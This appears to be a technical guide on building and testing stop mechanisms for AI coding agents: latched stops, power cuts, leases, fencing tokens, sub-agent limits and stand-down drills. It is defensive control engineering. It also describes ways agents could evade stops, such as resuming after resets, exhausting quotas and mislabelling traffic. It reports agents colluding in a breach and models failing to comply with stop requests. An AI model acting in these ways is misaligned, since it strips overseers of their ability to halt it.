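A reset fixes only faults that disappear when the machine restarts. If the cause is on the disk, the machine may reboot over and over, as Spirit did. A reset also erases working memory, so the cause may be hard to find later. For this reason, Barr thinks Toyota's software should have logged its errors.

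The greatest danger in resetting an agent's machine is that the agent will resume the task that caused the trouble. After the machine starts up, Docker or systemd restarts the container, and the harness reads its record and continues the task. A coding agent is safe when it is off, whereas in other systems the watchdog is meant to restart the system automatically. Barr argues that the Camry's monitoring chip should have reset the engine computer instead of stalling the car, because a driver would barely notice a reset at speed.

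In *Critical Regression*, an unverified report on Google's forum for AI developers, salvatorecorvaglia (2026) writes that Antigravity, Google's code editor with built-in agents, ran a processor at 100 percent while its agent was idle and took over 130 GB of memory on a Mac with 64 GB. The macOS kernel's watchdog then timed out and halted the machine, which happened ten times in a row by the user's count. Someone apparently on Google's staff blamed an extension that the company had since removed. The first user reported that the new version worked, but another still had the problem on a later one. The report doesn't establish what restarted the editor after each crash, but the repeated crashes illustrate how little a reset achieves when the same program can start again afterwards.

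### A stop that stays on

A watchdog on an agent's machine must trigger a latched stop, which stays in force until a person releases it. The machine may restart so that an engineer can log in and investigate, but the agent must stay stopped. No timer, restart policy or second agent should be able to release the latch.

It is better to keep the agent off by default and require a permit for each start than to write a "stopped" marker to disk when the watchdog fires, because a hardware reset leaves no time to write anything and the disk may be full. A person issues the permit, and the start-up program deletes it and confirms that the deletion has reached the disk before launching the harness. After any reset or power cut, there is no permit, so the start-up program leaves the agent off even if nothing worked during the failure.

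The permit has to be stored where the agent can't write, under an account it can't use. For stronger protection, the controller that cuts the power can hold the permit, so that a damaged or compromised machine can't issue its own. Any automatic restart of the harness that is still enabled must go through the same check.

False alarms cause longer outages when the stop is latched. If the watchdog fires at three in the morning, the agent may stay off until somebody arrives at nine. An operator who can't accept six lost hours needs a person on call. Automatic release after a delay would restart the agent whether or not it was faulty.

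## Stopping the agent from outside its machine

A watchdog acts only when signs of health stop arriving. A broken machine can keep sending them, and it then has to be stopped from outside. In February 2013, NASA's Mars rover Curiosity was in this state, and engineers ended it with a command that bypassed the rover's software.

### How controllers switched Curiosity to its other computer

Curiosity has two main computers, A and B, and only one runs the rover at a time. The computers shut down several times a day so the batteries can recharge. On the rover's 200th Martian day, errors in computer A's flash memory left several software tasks hanging, and the computer couldn't shut down. The watchdog timers should have forced a restart, but they kept getting reset before they reached zero. The rover could have run short of power within three to six days.

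According to NASA JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* (2013), the rover was in contact at every scheduled time that day, but it sent only its current status and no recorded data. The status showed that it hadn't gone to sleep as planned. In *Curiosity rover suffers computer glitch on Mars*, Harwood (2013) quotes the project manager, Richard Cook, who thought that some parts of the software were working while others waited for the memory.

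Within 16 hours of the first error message, controllers sent a hardware command that switched the rover to computer B without involving the flight software. Radio tones from the rover then confirmed the switch. Because the rover carried out this command, R&D World's later description of it as "uncommandable" is too strong. The rover had failed to complete a shutdown it had planned for itself, whereas on Spirit a shutdown command from Earth failed too.

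Computer B, the replacement, had the same software and kind of flash memory as computer A, so it wasn't fully independent. The Sun was also due to interrupt commands 35 days later. Engineers eventually traced the errors to a single memory chip, isolated the bad part of the flash and restored computer A with half its file storage. R&D World reports that more than five years later, when computer B could no longer store science data, engineers recommended switching back to A.

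They also added a watchdog that limits how long the computer may stay on. A half-working program can't get around this limit by continuing to send signs of health, because the limit doesn't depend on them.

### Five ways to cut off a machine

An engineer can stop an agent's machine, or make it harmless, by acting on something outside it. None of the methods below needs memory or processor time from the operating system the agent runs on. The delays given are rough planning figures, which the engineer should replace with measurements.

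| Means | What has to work | Delay | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the virtual machine from its host | The host's management software, with memory and processor time on the host | 1 to 5 seconds if forced | Sub-agents and remote jobs |
| Block the machine's network | A switch or firewall outside the machine | About a second | The test run, edits to local files, sub-agents |
| Revoke credentials | The service that issues them and every service that accepts them | Seconds to an hour | Local work, and sessions that are already open |
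| Refuse model calls | The model provider, or a gateway in front of it | Until the current reply ends | Tool calls that the model has already requested |
| Cut the power | A management controller or switched outlet, on its own network | Up to 5 seconds | Everything on other machines |

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a physical one, called the host. The host can stop a virtual machine without its cooperation, and many management tools have two commands for this. One sends a shutdown request to the operating system inside and may wait a minute or more for it to finish, which is useless if that system has no memory left. The engineer needs the other command, which forces the virtual machine to stop. On a Linux host, a virtual machine is usually an ordinary process, so waiting on failed storage can delay its termination, as with any other process. The host also needs spare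 memory of its own, which the virtual machines can together exhaust if an operator has assigned them more memory than the host has.

An engineer who blocks the agent's network access may also have to close existing connections, because some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections. A complete block also shuts out the engineer, so it's better to leave one management address open or have another route to the machine.

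How soon revoking a credential takes effect depends on how each service checks it. A service that checks every request with the issuer rejects the credential at once. Many services instead accept a signed token, which they verify without contacting the issuer, so the token keeps working until it expires, often an hour after it was issued. Databases commonly check a password only when a session begins. If the test run already has a database connection open, changing the password doesn't affect it, and somebody has to end the session at the database.

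If model calls are refused, the harness can still carry out every tool call in the model's last reply. A brief refusal achieves little because the harness may keep retrying, as Joshi's did. Even a longer refusal fails if the harness has credentials for a second provider.

Cutting the power ends everything on the machine. Most servers have a management controller, a small computer on the main board with its own processor and memory, which runs even when the server is off. It can switch the server off within seconds. The controller sometimes shares the server's network port, and a fault in that port then disables both the agent's connection and this way of stopping it. A switched outlet can also cut the power, but many servers have two power supplies, so both outlets have to be off. A laptop keeps running on its battery. Some servers switch themselves back on when power returns, which is safe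 only if the agent needs a permit to start. People who rent a virtual machine normally can't reach any of this hardware and have to use the provider's forced stop.

Cutting the power stops the coding agent's 16 GB machine, while revoking credentials and refusing model calls limit its sub-agents. The controller should start all three actions at once. If each takes up to 5 seconds, all three finish within 5 seconds when run in parallel, but can take up to 15 when run one after another.

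### When a stop order gets no answer

Suppose the engineer sends a stop order to the exhausted machine and gets no reply for 15 seconds. The order may have been lost, or it may have arrived and be waiting for memory. The agent may have stopped and only its reply been lost, or the machine may be dead. The engineer can't tell which of these has happened, even by sending the order again.

Clusters, which are groups of servers that can take over one another's work, face this problem whenever a server stops responding. If server A has only lost its connection to server B, and B takes over A's database, both may write to the same disk and corrupt the data. Clusters guard against this by fencing the unresponsive server, which means cutting off its power or its access to the shared storage before another server takes over its work.

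The confirmation comes from the device that cut off server A's power or storage access. An outlet can report that it is off, and a storage system can report that it now refuses A's requests, whatever A is doing. If no confirmation arrives, a properly configured cluster does not restart A's work on another server. Users then lose the service for a while, but that is easier to fix than a damaged database.

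An engineer who wants a new agent to finish the repair should cut the old machine's power, confirm at the outlet that it is off, revoke the old agent's access to the repository, and only then start the replacement. Kubernetes' forced deletion doesn't wait for confirmation that the old agent has stopped, so it can leave two agents with the same name.

When the machine's power supply fails, which is a common case, the management controller loses power too and can't confirm that the machine is off. The engineer can't tell whether the machine has lost power or the controller's network cable is broken. A switched outlet on a different power feed can still report its status. Barring the old agent from the repository is a useful second method because it doesn't require knowing whether the machine is on.

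### Authority that expires

Fencing still requires an order to reach some device. A lease removes that requirement, because the agent's authority ends unless somebody renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a server. For example, a workstation with a 10-second lease on a program can use its copy for that time without checking with the server, and the server won't let anyone change the original without the workstation's approval. If the workstation becomes unreachable, the server waits until the lease runs out, when the workstation stops relying on its copy, and then makes the change.

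The holder's time is slightly shorter than the server's. Gray and Cheriton give it as:

holder's term = max(0, server's term − (travel time + 2 × processing time) − clock allowance)

The holder can use a lease for its full length minus the time it takes to arrive and an allowance for any disagreement between the clocks. If a 30-second lease takes 0.1 seconds to travel and 0.05 seconds to process at each end, and the clock allowance is 0.3 seconds, the holder can use it for 30 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 29.5 seconds.

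An agent needs one more term. Using a local copy of a file takes almost no time, but a tool call that starts just before the lease expires can go on for a while afterwards. If the holder doesn't subtract the clock allowance itself, whoever is waiting has to add it:

latest effect = last renewal + lease term + clock error + longest operation

With a 30-second lease, 0.3 seconds of clock error and operations that take up to 15 seconds, the last effect comes at most 30 + 0.3 + 15 = 45.3 seconds after the last renewal. The harness has to start its timer when it sends the renewal request, because starting it when the reply arrives would add the reply's travel time to that limit.

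This just misses the 45-second requirement, even if the fault also cuts the connection and so prevents later renewals. A 29-second lease would meet it, at 44.3 seconds. If the connection survives, the lease server (the program that grants and renews leases) may keep renewing the lease during the 25 seconds spent detecting the fault and deciding how to respond. If the stop order is then lost, the last effect can come 25 + 45.3 = 70.3 seconds after the fault. To stay within 45 seconds in that case too, the engineer could use a 10-second lease and limit operations to 9 seconds, which gives 25 + 10 + 0.3 + 9 = 44.3 seconds.

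According to Gray and Cheriton, clock errors are dangerous when the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, because the holder then keeps using a lease that the server considers expired. The opposite errors only cause extra renewals. The clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as each runs at nearly the right speed and the lease states a duration. An allowance of 0.3 seconds in 30 is 1 percent, far more than a healthy computer clock gains or loses.

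The 15-second figure for the longest operation is much less reliable on an exhausted machine. Suppose the harness checks its lease, finds a second left and prepares a payment. Then memory runs out and the thread stalls for ten minutes. When it resumes, it sends the payment because it has already checked the lease. The formula holds only if something outside the machine enforces the limit. The simplest arrangement is a gateway that holds the agent's credentials and checks the lease on every request, so it would block the late payment. Local tool processes don't check leases, so the machine's own controller should also cut the power when the lease expires.

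### Refusing late writes

If a request can reach a service without passing through the gateway, the service itself can refuse it, provided each lease has a number called a fencing token. The lease server increases the number by one for each new lease but keeps it the same for renewals, and the agent sends its number with each write.

Say the coding agent holds number 33 when it stalls. Its lease expires, and a replacement gets number 34 and writes to the repository. The repository records 34 as the highest number it has received. When the old agent resumes and sends a write with number 33, the repository rejects it. The check doesn't use a clock, and it works no matter how long the old agent was stalled.

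Fencing tokens need a small addition when the aim is to stop an agent rather than replace it. If nobody has taken a new lease, 33 is still the highest number the repository has received, so the repository will accept the late write. The lease server has to send the repository a new minimum of 34 as part of the stop. If this message can't get through, the engineer must again rely on the lease expiring.

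The receiving system also has to support the check. A database can compare the number in the same transaction as the write. An ordinary email service can't check the number, so it's better to send messages through the gateway.

### The cost to healthy agents

A lease stops a healthy agent if its renewals can't get through. With a 30-second lease renewed every 10 seconds, a 20-second interruption may be enough if it begins just before a renewal is due. With a 10-second lease renewed every 3 seconds, 7 seconds may be enough. A shorter lease limits a faulty agent to fewer actions, but it also means that brief network faults interrupt healthy agents more often.

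Lease renewals add little traffic. In the file system that Gray and Cheriton studied, the server handled about 4.5 percent more traffic with 10-second leases than with leases that never expired. They expected somewhat longer leases to be worthwhile on a slower network, though still between 10 and 30 seconds.

They also describe the Andrew file system, which made the opposite choice. It let a workstation use its copy of a file until the server told it of a change. If the server couldn't reach the workstation, it made the change anyway, and the workstation could go on using the outdated copy until its next check, up to ten minutes later. An agent with a permanent credential is in much the same position, except that it may never check again.

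An operator can limit the harm from network faults by treating a lapsed lease differently from an ordered stop. After such a fault, the lease server can grant a new lease automatically if nobody has ordered a stop and no supervisor has reported a fault. The server needs to keep stop orders on disk so that it still refuses new leases to stopped agents after it restarts. A lapsed lease should suspend the agent rather than kill it if memory allows, so that a half-minute fault doesn't destroy hours of work.

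If the lease server fails, every agent that depends on it stops. Running several copies of the server makes this less likely, but a copy that hasn't received an agent's stop order might renew that agent's lease. Requiring a majority of the copies to record each stop order and approve each renewal prevents this.

### Sub-agents and remote jobs

A supervisor can use the record of agents kept outside the machine to send a stop order directly to each sub-agent, as long as that record includes sub-agents of sub-agents. If each harness instead passes the order to the sub-agents it started, a harness that has run out of memory or processing time keeps the order from reaching any sub-agent below it.

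Leases cover the case in which the order never arrives, but the way they are granted matters. Suppose each parent renews its children's 30-second leases, and the parent at the top dies just after a renewal. Its child can continue for 30.3 seconds and may renew the grandchild's lease at the very end. The grandchild then has another 30.3 seconds. With d levels below the dead parent, the last effect can come after:

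d × 30.3 + 15 seconds

For five levels, that is 166.5 seconds. The fix is to forbid agents from granting leases that outlast their own. All the leases in the tree then expire by the same time. If every machine counts to that time with an error of at most 0.3 seconds, the limit is 45.3 seconds at any depth.

A lifespan is a stricter limit that renewals cannot extend. If the documentation sub-agent should need 20 minutes, the engineer might give it 30. A lifespan catches a sub-agent that everybody has forgotten but some program keeps renewing, much as the limit on Curiosity's time awake catches a computer that keeps resetting its watchdogs. It also works when the parent has failed from lack of memory or processing time, because the end time was fixed at launch and the timer runs on another machine. The timer should run in the service that issues the sub-agent's credentials or in a controller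 on the sub-agent's host, rather than in the sub-agent's harness, which could run out of resources too.

If every agent starts two sub-agents, there are 2,047 agents after ten generations unless their number is capped. With a cap of 10, each taking 2 actions a second, the agents can start about 606 actions in the 30.3 seconds before their leases expire. The service that issues credentials can enforce the cap by refusing them to an eleventh agent. It should count a silent agent until its lease has expired and its longest operation has had time to finish, because the agent may still be running. Otherwise, if a network fault cut off ten working agents, their parent could start ten more while the first ten were still running.

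Remote jobs need their own time limits, because a compiler running on a rented server won't stop when a lease expires. Most job schedulers accept a maximum running time with each job and enforce it themselves. The harness should be unable to submit a job without this limit, and the record of jobs kept outside the machine should include each job's number so that the supervisor can cancel the job before it reaches the limit.

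These arrangements assume that one organisation controls every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, calls this singular governance and distinguishes it from two harder cases. Under federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can control the whole system. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. The risks the framework covers include agent populations that replicate and oversight that is overwhelmed before people can intervene.

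If the coding agent hires another company's agent to write the documentation, the engineer can refuse the outside agent access to the repository but can't end its processes. The contract between the companies can limit how long the agent runs and require a way to cancel the work. In an open environment there may be nobody to sign such a contract, so the engineer can only limit what the outside agent receives, by giving it a credential that expires, a fixed payment and access to as few files as possible.

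### When the control channel is exhausted

Stop orders, renewals and credential changes travel over a network, which can run out of capacity just as a machine can run out of memory. Google Cloud (2019) describes one such case in detail. On 2 June 2019, buggy maintenance software shut down the programs that control Google's network in several locations at once. The network kept running without them for a few minutes, but then routes between some locations disappeared and the remaining links became congested.

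Google's engineers received an alert two minutes after the failure began, but their diagnostic tools had to compete for the same congested network, and failures of those tools significantly slowed the work. The backup plans, which included travelling to secure facilities and lowering the priority of less important traffic, also took time. The engineers halted the maintenance software at 13:01, 76 minutes after the failure began. An agent taking 2 actions a second could take 9,120 actions in that time. To restore the network, the engineers then had to rebuild lost configuration data, and full service didn't return until 16:10.

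Virtual machines in four regions were unreachable throughout the outage, yet administrative requests for virtual machines failed only 1.2 percent of the time on average. An operator could perhaps have stopped an agent by shutting down its machine, even without being able to log in. But Google Cloud doesn't break that average down by region, and the failure rate in those four may have been much higher. The web console also loaded slowly, partly or not at all for customers, so an engineer who knew only the console might have had no way to send the shutdown request.

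Changes to permissions can get stuck in the same way. Google's Cloud Endpoints service, which manages access to customers' programs, failed to distribute half of its configuration changes for almost two days. Existing services kept running with their old settings. If revoking an agent's access had required such a change, the agent might have kept its access until the fault was fixed. Requests to newly created services failed, unless the customer had turned on an option that lets requests through when the access check is unavailable. That option makes sense for a shop that wants to stay open, but a gateway that controls an agent's actions should block them when the check is unavailable.

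Google drew the opposite conclusion for its network and planned to let it run longer without its control programs. A network that stops whenever its control programs disappear would turn a small fault into a large outage. For an agent, continuing when no one can stop it is more dangerous than stopping unnecessarily, at least where a pause does little harm.

Prioritizing urgent traffic helps with congestion but didn't solve it here. The Next Web (2019) quotes an earlier statement from Google that its network correctly dropped large, less urgent traffic to preserve small, urgent flows. Stop orders are small and urgent, so they would benefit from such a rule. But the engineers' tools still worked poorly, and an agent that can label its own traffic urgent would defeat the rule. The network equipment should therefore do the labelling, and it should reserve a minimum share of bandwidth that only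 control traffic can use.

That share can be small. If a stop order takes 1 KB and there are 1,000 agents, one round of orders comes to 1 MB, or 8 megabits. A reserved 10 megabits a second carries it in 0.8 seconds. Renewals for the same agents every 10 seconds need less than a tenth of this capacity. The reservation has to cover every link on the route, since one congested link can delay the order.

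Cloud providers limit how many management requests an account can make in a given time. If the agent and its supervisor share an account, the agent can use up this allowance by repeatedly listing and starting servers, and the provider will then refuse the supervisor's request to terminate the agent's machine. Giving the supervisor a separate account with permission to terminate the agent's machines usually avoids this, although some limits apply to the whole organisation.

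Reserved capacity doesn't help if the shared network fails completely. The engineer then needs an out-of-band route, meaning hardware or a network that the agent's machine and traffic don't share. For the 16 GB machine, this could be a mobile data connection to the controller that switches the power. The login for that route mustn't depend on the company's usual identity service, and the address and instructions have to be available when the company's internal website isn't. The route also needs strong protection, because whoever controls it can switch off the machine.

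Google's engineers had such fallbacks but still lost time getting to them, so the controller should act as soon as the lease expires, without waiting for a person. People can use the out-of-band route to confirm that the power is off.

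## Testing whether the stop works

The coding agent now has five stop paths: the harness's own cleanup, the supervisor's write to cgroup.kill, the watchdog, the power cut and the expiring lease. To find out whether they work on an exhausted machine, an engineer has to exhaust one. The tests will crash the machine many times and may damage its files. Most of the tests can run on a virtual machine that the tester restores from a saved copy after every trial. Tests of the watchdog and the power cut also need a spare physical server, because both depend on real hardware.

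### A grid of shortages and stop paths

The shortages to test are memory, processor time, process slots, disk and network. Each is tested alone and in combination with each of the others, which gives five single shortages and ten pairs. A run with no shortage, for comparison, brings the total to 16 conditions. Testing five stop paths under each condition makes 80 combinations. The pairs matter because one shortage can disable the response to another. For example, a supervisor that can't reach a sub-agent over the network may stall while logging that failure to a full disk.

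To test one stop path, the tester has to disable those that would act before it. If the supervisor always kills the container after 8 seconds, no trial reaches the power cut, and a faulty outlet goes unnoticed. For the power-cut trials, the harness should therefore ignore SIGTERM, and the tester should suspend the supervisor beforehand. Trials with the network disconnected test whether the supervisor acts without outside approval or the lease expires on time.

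The result also depends on when the stop happens. Joshi recommends stopping the harness before it sends a model request, while a reply is arriving, while the harness waits for a person's approval, during a slow add-on script, during a tool call and during a retry wait. The approval and script tests should each run thirty times to catch faults that depend on timing.

Whether a pause stops an action can depend on when the action is scheduled. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Each workflow paused once for a person's approval. During the pause, LangGraph ran all 577 actions it had scheduled in the same step as the approval request, but none of the 331 independent actions in later steps. A tester who checked only later steps would have concluded that the pause worked.

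Most trials don't need a real model. Joshi and Khan both used scripts that request prearranged tool calls, which makes trials inexpensive and repeatable. A few trials should still use the real model in a long session, because a stop that waits for the model's reply can slow down as the conversation grows. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports a run in which a robot-control agent's typical time to complete an operator's command rose from 17.6 seconds in the early turns to 85 seconds in the late ones. That run didn't use caching, which lets the provider avoid reprocessing the same text.

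### Timing the last outside effect

When a stop command returns, it may mean only that some program has accepted it. Khan tested six agent frameworks, having defined a failed cancellation in advance as an action that takes effect after the framework has reported the run as cancelled. All six failed in at least one configuration. In the five Python frameworks, the action came from a tool running on a separate thread that the cancellation didn't reach. One of these, CrewAI, also reported a timeout only after the tool had finished and its action had taken effect. Khan used tiny test workflows and didn't impose any shortage of memory or processing time.

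Khan timed each action at the point after which the tool can't take it back, such as when it hands over an email for delivery. A tester can do much the same by having the agent's test tool send a numbered entry twice a second to a recorder on another machine. If the stop order is also logged there, both times come from the same clock:

stop latency = arrival of the last entry − time of the stop order

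If the tester orders a stop at 100 seconds, the command reports success at 100.4, and the last entry arrives at 109.7, the stop latency is 9.7 seconds. Each sub-agent needs its own series of entries. In trials without a network, a virtual machine can send its entries through a simulated serial port, which the host can record.

The recorder should keep running for at least ten more minutes, in case the shortage ends and the agent resumes, or a stuck write completes. Stopping the agent can also start new work, as Lu (2026) explains in *Safe AI Evaluation*, because another program may be set to start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent.

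For the coding agent's full stop, a trial fails if any entry arrives more than 20 seconds after the order (the 15 seconds the controller allows, plus 5 for the power cut). A trial doesn't count if the shortage had ended before the tester gave the order, or if the OOM killer had already killed the agent, leaving nothing to stop.

### What the test tools can reproduce

The usual load generator on Linux is stress-ng, which can overload the processor, memory, disk and many kernel functions. Its manual, *stress-ng*, warns that running it as the administrator makes its load processes unkillable when memory is low. The OOM killer then kills another process, quite possibly the harness, which would make the trial look like a successful stop. The tester should therefore run stress-ng from an ordinary account.

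By default, stress-ng restarts a load process that the OOM killer has ended, according to an older Ubuntu copy of the manual, which makes it suitable for testing a lasting shortage. With restarts turned off, the tester can check whether the agent resumes once the shortage ends. The "pathological" option enables loads that can hang a machine before the OOM killer acts, and these are a good test of the watchdog and the power cut. According to the manual, stress-ng was never meant to be a precise benchmark, so the tester should measure the shortage in each trial instead of assuming that the same settings always produce the same shortage.

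Control group limits are more precise. In *TenonAgent* (2026), tool calls essentially stalled when they needed more memory than a strict memory.high threshold, such as 400 MB. A tester can set a threshold this strict to make the harness miss its cleanup deadline, then check that the forced stop follows on time.

Fault injection makes the kernel report a failure on purpose. The Linux kernel document *Fault injection capabilities infrastructure* lists memory allocations, access to a program's memory, locks and disk operations among the things it can make fail. The kernel must be built with this feature, which most standard kernels leave out. An older version of the document describes a mode for testing a single system call, in which the tester makes the first operation that can fail do so, then the second, and so on until the call completes without a fault. This mode can thoroughly test the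 supervisor's write to cgroup.kill.

An injected failure returns an error at once, but a program in a real shortage often has to wait, so a supervisor can handle every injected error correctly and still hang when memory runs out. The tester needs to test with both injected failures and real shortages.

| Shortage | A way to create it | What it doesn't reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | stress-ng outside the agent's group, until the machine runs short | The locks that a real test run would hold |
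| Processor time | Hundreds of busy threads, then one at real-time priority on each core | Delays from faulty hardware or drivers |
| Process slots | A program that starts idle processes until the kernel refuses | The processor load of a program that keeps copying itself |
| Disk | One large file that fills the disk | A disk that stops responding, for which the tester can suspend a virtual disk |
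| Network | A firewall rule that silently drops traffic | Congestion, which needs a separate trial with limited bandwidth |

### Why a full container is not a full machine

When a trial fills the coding agent's container to its 10 GB limit, the rest of the machine still has about 6 GB, so the supervisor and the kernel can still get memory. Such a trial shows that the limit protects the machine, but it doesn't show whether the supervisor can stop the agent when the supervisor is waiting for memory or the whole machine is thrashing.

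The memory tests therefore need two versions. In one, the agent uses up its own group's memory. In the other, a load outside that group uses up the whole machine's memory, as another program or a faulty driver might. A virtual machine suits the second version because it has its own kernel, which can run out of memory while the host has enough left to record the result. If the host's disk is faster than the real machine's, thrashing will be milder in the test than in practice.

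### How many clean trials are enough

If a stop fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 300 = 1 percent. A stop that failed 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 trials with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent.

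A few successful trials are weak evidence that a stop works reliably. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. A fault that occurs in a tenth of all runs has a 35 percent chance of not appearing in ten runs and a 4 percent chance of not appearing in thirty.

If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent. The engineer should find the cause, repair it and restart the count from zero. Repeating the 300 trials until a set happens to have no failures would make the bound meaningless.

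The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose 300 trials consist of 30 different tasks, each run ten times, and the result depends only on the task. The engineer then has only 30 independent results, so the bound is 10 percent. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI models, accounts for this by treating all the responses from one task as a unit when calculating error margins.

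The bound applies only to the conditions tested. A stop that works in three hundred trials with a full disk may still fail when the disk has stopped responding, and a new kernel may behave differently from the old one. Lu recommends checking again whenever the relevant configuration changes.

Each trial takes 12 minutes, including the ten minutes of listening, so running all 80 combinations 300 times each would take one machine 200 days. Running each combination ten times takes less than a week and reveals the frequent faults. The engineer can then run 300 trials of each of the few combinations that matter most, starting with the forced stop and the power cut on a machine with no free memory. Each set of 300 takes 60 hours on one machine, or 6 hours on ten.

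### When two stops fail together

Two stops that each fail 1 percent of the time would both fail only 0.01 percent of the time (1% × 1%) if their failures were independent. In practice, some failures have a shared cause. If a tenth of each stop's failures come from a cause that disables both, the calculation is:

0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%

The two stops fail together about eleven times as often as multiplying their failure rates suggests. A third stop with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared 0.1 percent remains however many stops the engineer adds. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure.

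Resource exhaustion can make both stops fail at once, because a machine without free memory can stall both the harness's cleanup and the supervisor's kill. If each stop fails 1 percent of the time and half of those failures come from exhaustion, both fail together about 0.5 percent of the time, so adding the second stop only halves the risk. A separate controller that cuts the power avoids this problem, but it may share other points of failure with the supervisor, such as a login service, a configuration file or a network switch.

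*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls it a key challenge to design monitors whose failures are independent of the agent's. Monitors that are AI agents have the same reliability problems as the agents they watch. Lu warns that different supervisors may rely on the same incorrect information, so their agreement doesn't establish that an action is safe.

Testing alone can't establish how often two good stops fail together. Supporting a claim that they do so only 0.11 percent of the time would take about 2,700 trials without a joint failure. It is quicker to list everything each stop needs and look for items on both lists. The tester can then remove each shared item in turn and check whether anything still stops the agent.

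### Faults that stay hidden between tests

A rarely used stop can break without anybody noticing. The controller's password may expire, or somebody may unplug the cable to the switched outlet. The agent keeps working normally, so the fault stays hidden until a test or an emergency.

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, uses an approximation for such cases. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ and a test every T years finds and repairs them, each lasts for half the interval on average. The share of the time that the stop is out of order is about:

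λT ÷ 2

With one hidden failure in ten years, λ is 0.1 a year. Yearly tests then give 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 5 percent, and monthly tests give 0.1 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.4 percent. The 5 percent from yearly tests would be five times the 1 percent bound from 300 clean trials.

The formula assumes that every test finds every fault. Suppose a fifth of the hidden failures show up only when memory runs out, and the monthly test uses a machine with enough memory. These failures occur at a rate of 0.02 a year and can remain undetected for the machine's whole life. Over ten years, the stop would be out of order about 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 10 percent of the time, on average, and the monthly tests would not reveal it. At least some of the regular tests therefore need to exhaust the machine's memory.

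Software also tends to fail when somebody changes it, so in addition to scheduled tests, a short set of trials should follow every update to the kernel, the harness, the supervisor or their settings. A test can leave a fault behind, for example if the tester forgets to restart the supervisor, so it should end with a check that every stop path is active again.

### The stand-down drill

Regular tests also have to include the agents on other machines and the people who order the stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* sets out a "stand-down drill", proposed in November 2026. The organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have ceased all activity and can no longer access any system. It should give agents no access until they have passed the drill.

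The drill has to cover agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss coordination between them. The article cites an investigation of the Hugging Face breach by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In the breach, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

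In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a more detailed drill for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a notice to a supplier and an account update that are still waiting in a queue. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. Somebody then checks independently that the queued actions and delegated tasks have stopped, the credentials no longer work and the logs recorded what happened. Tsipursky doesn't accept a green light on a dashboard as evidence. The drill doesn't include a shortage of memory or processing time, so the coding agent's engineer should run it again with the harness's machine out of memory.

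*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review commentary on military AI, calls on defence programmes to show "under stress" that they can revoke an agent's authority across every delegated process. It says they should also prove that essential work can continue without the AI, which makes people more willing to use the stop. The article describes an incident in July in which the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

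US agencies published voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026 that includes drills, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should also check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

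Searches of research papers from mid-2025 to November 2026 found no published test of an AI agent's stop on a machine that had run out of memory, processor time or process slots. Companies may have run such tests privately. The largest experiment on stopping agents found in these searches, by Biyani and colleagues, sent 63,000 stop requests to seven models and scored their replies. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The experiment represented a shortage only with a sentence saying that the agent had used 95 percent of its token budget. One model responded that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

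*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reviews tools that deliberately cause faults in agent systems by altering model replies, disturbing messages between agents or making tool and API calls fail. These tools can test how a harness handles errors, but a failed API call doesn't use up the machine's memory. An engineer who needs evidence about exhaustion will have to run a test that exhausts the machine.

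### Acceptance checklist

The figures below are for the coding agent. The engineer should accept the stop only if every line is met, and should keep the records where the agent can't change them.

| What to check | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Coverage | A written list of every harness, sub-agent, remote job and scheduled message, with a successful test of stopping or cancelling each |
| Shortages | At least ten trials of all 80 combinations, with proof that the shortage was in force when the tester gave the order |
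| Whole-machine memory | Trials in which a load outside the agent's group used up the machine's memory |
| Latency | No outside effect more than 20 seconds after the order, by the recorder's clock |
| Failure rate | 300 independent clean trials each for the forced stop and the power cut with no free memory |
| Graceful stop | Trials in which the cleanup hung and the forced stop still came on time |
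| Files | Every file in the repository is either the old version or the complete new one after each trial |
| Independence | A list of what each stop needs, and a trial without each shared item |
| Loss of contact | The agent's authority ended on time when no order could reach it |
| Verification | A program outside the agent found no running process, pending task or working credential |
| No restart | The agent stayed off after the shortage ended and after the machine rebooted |
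| People | The engineer on duty completed the drill using only the out-of-band route |
| Retesting | A monthly date, a named person and a rule that no update goes live without new trials |
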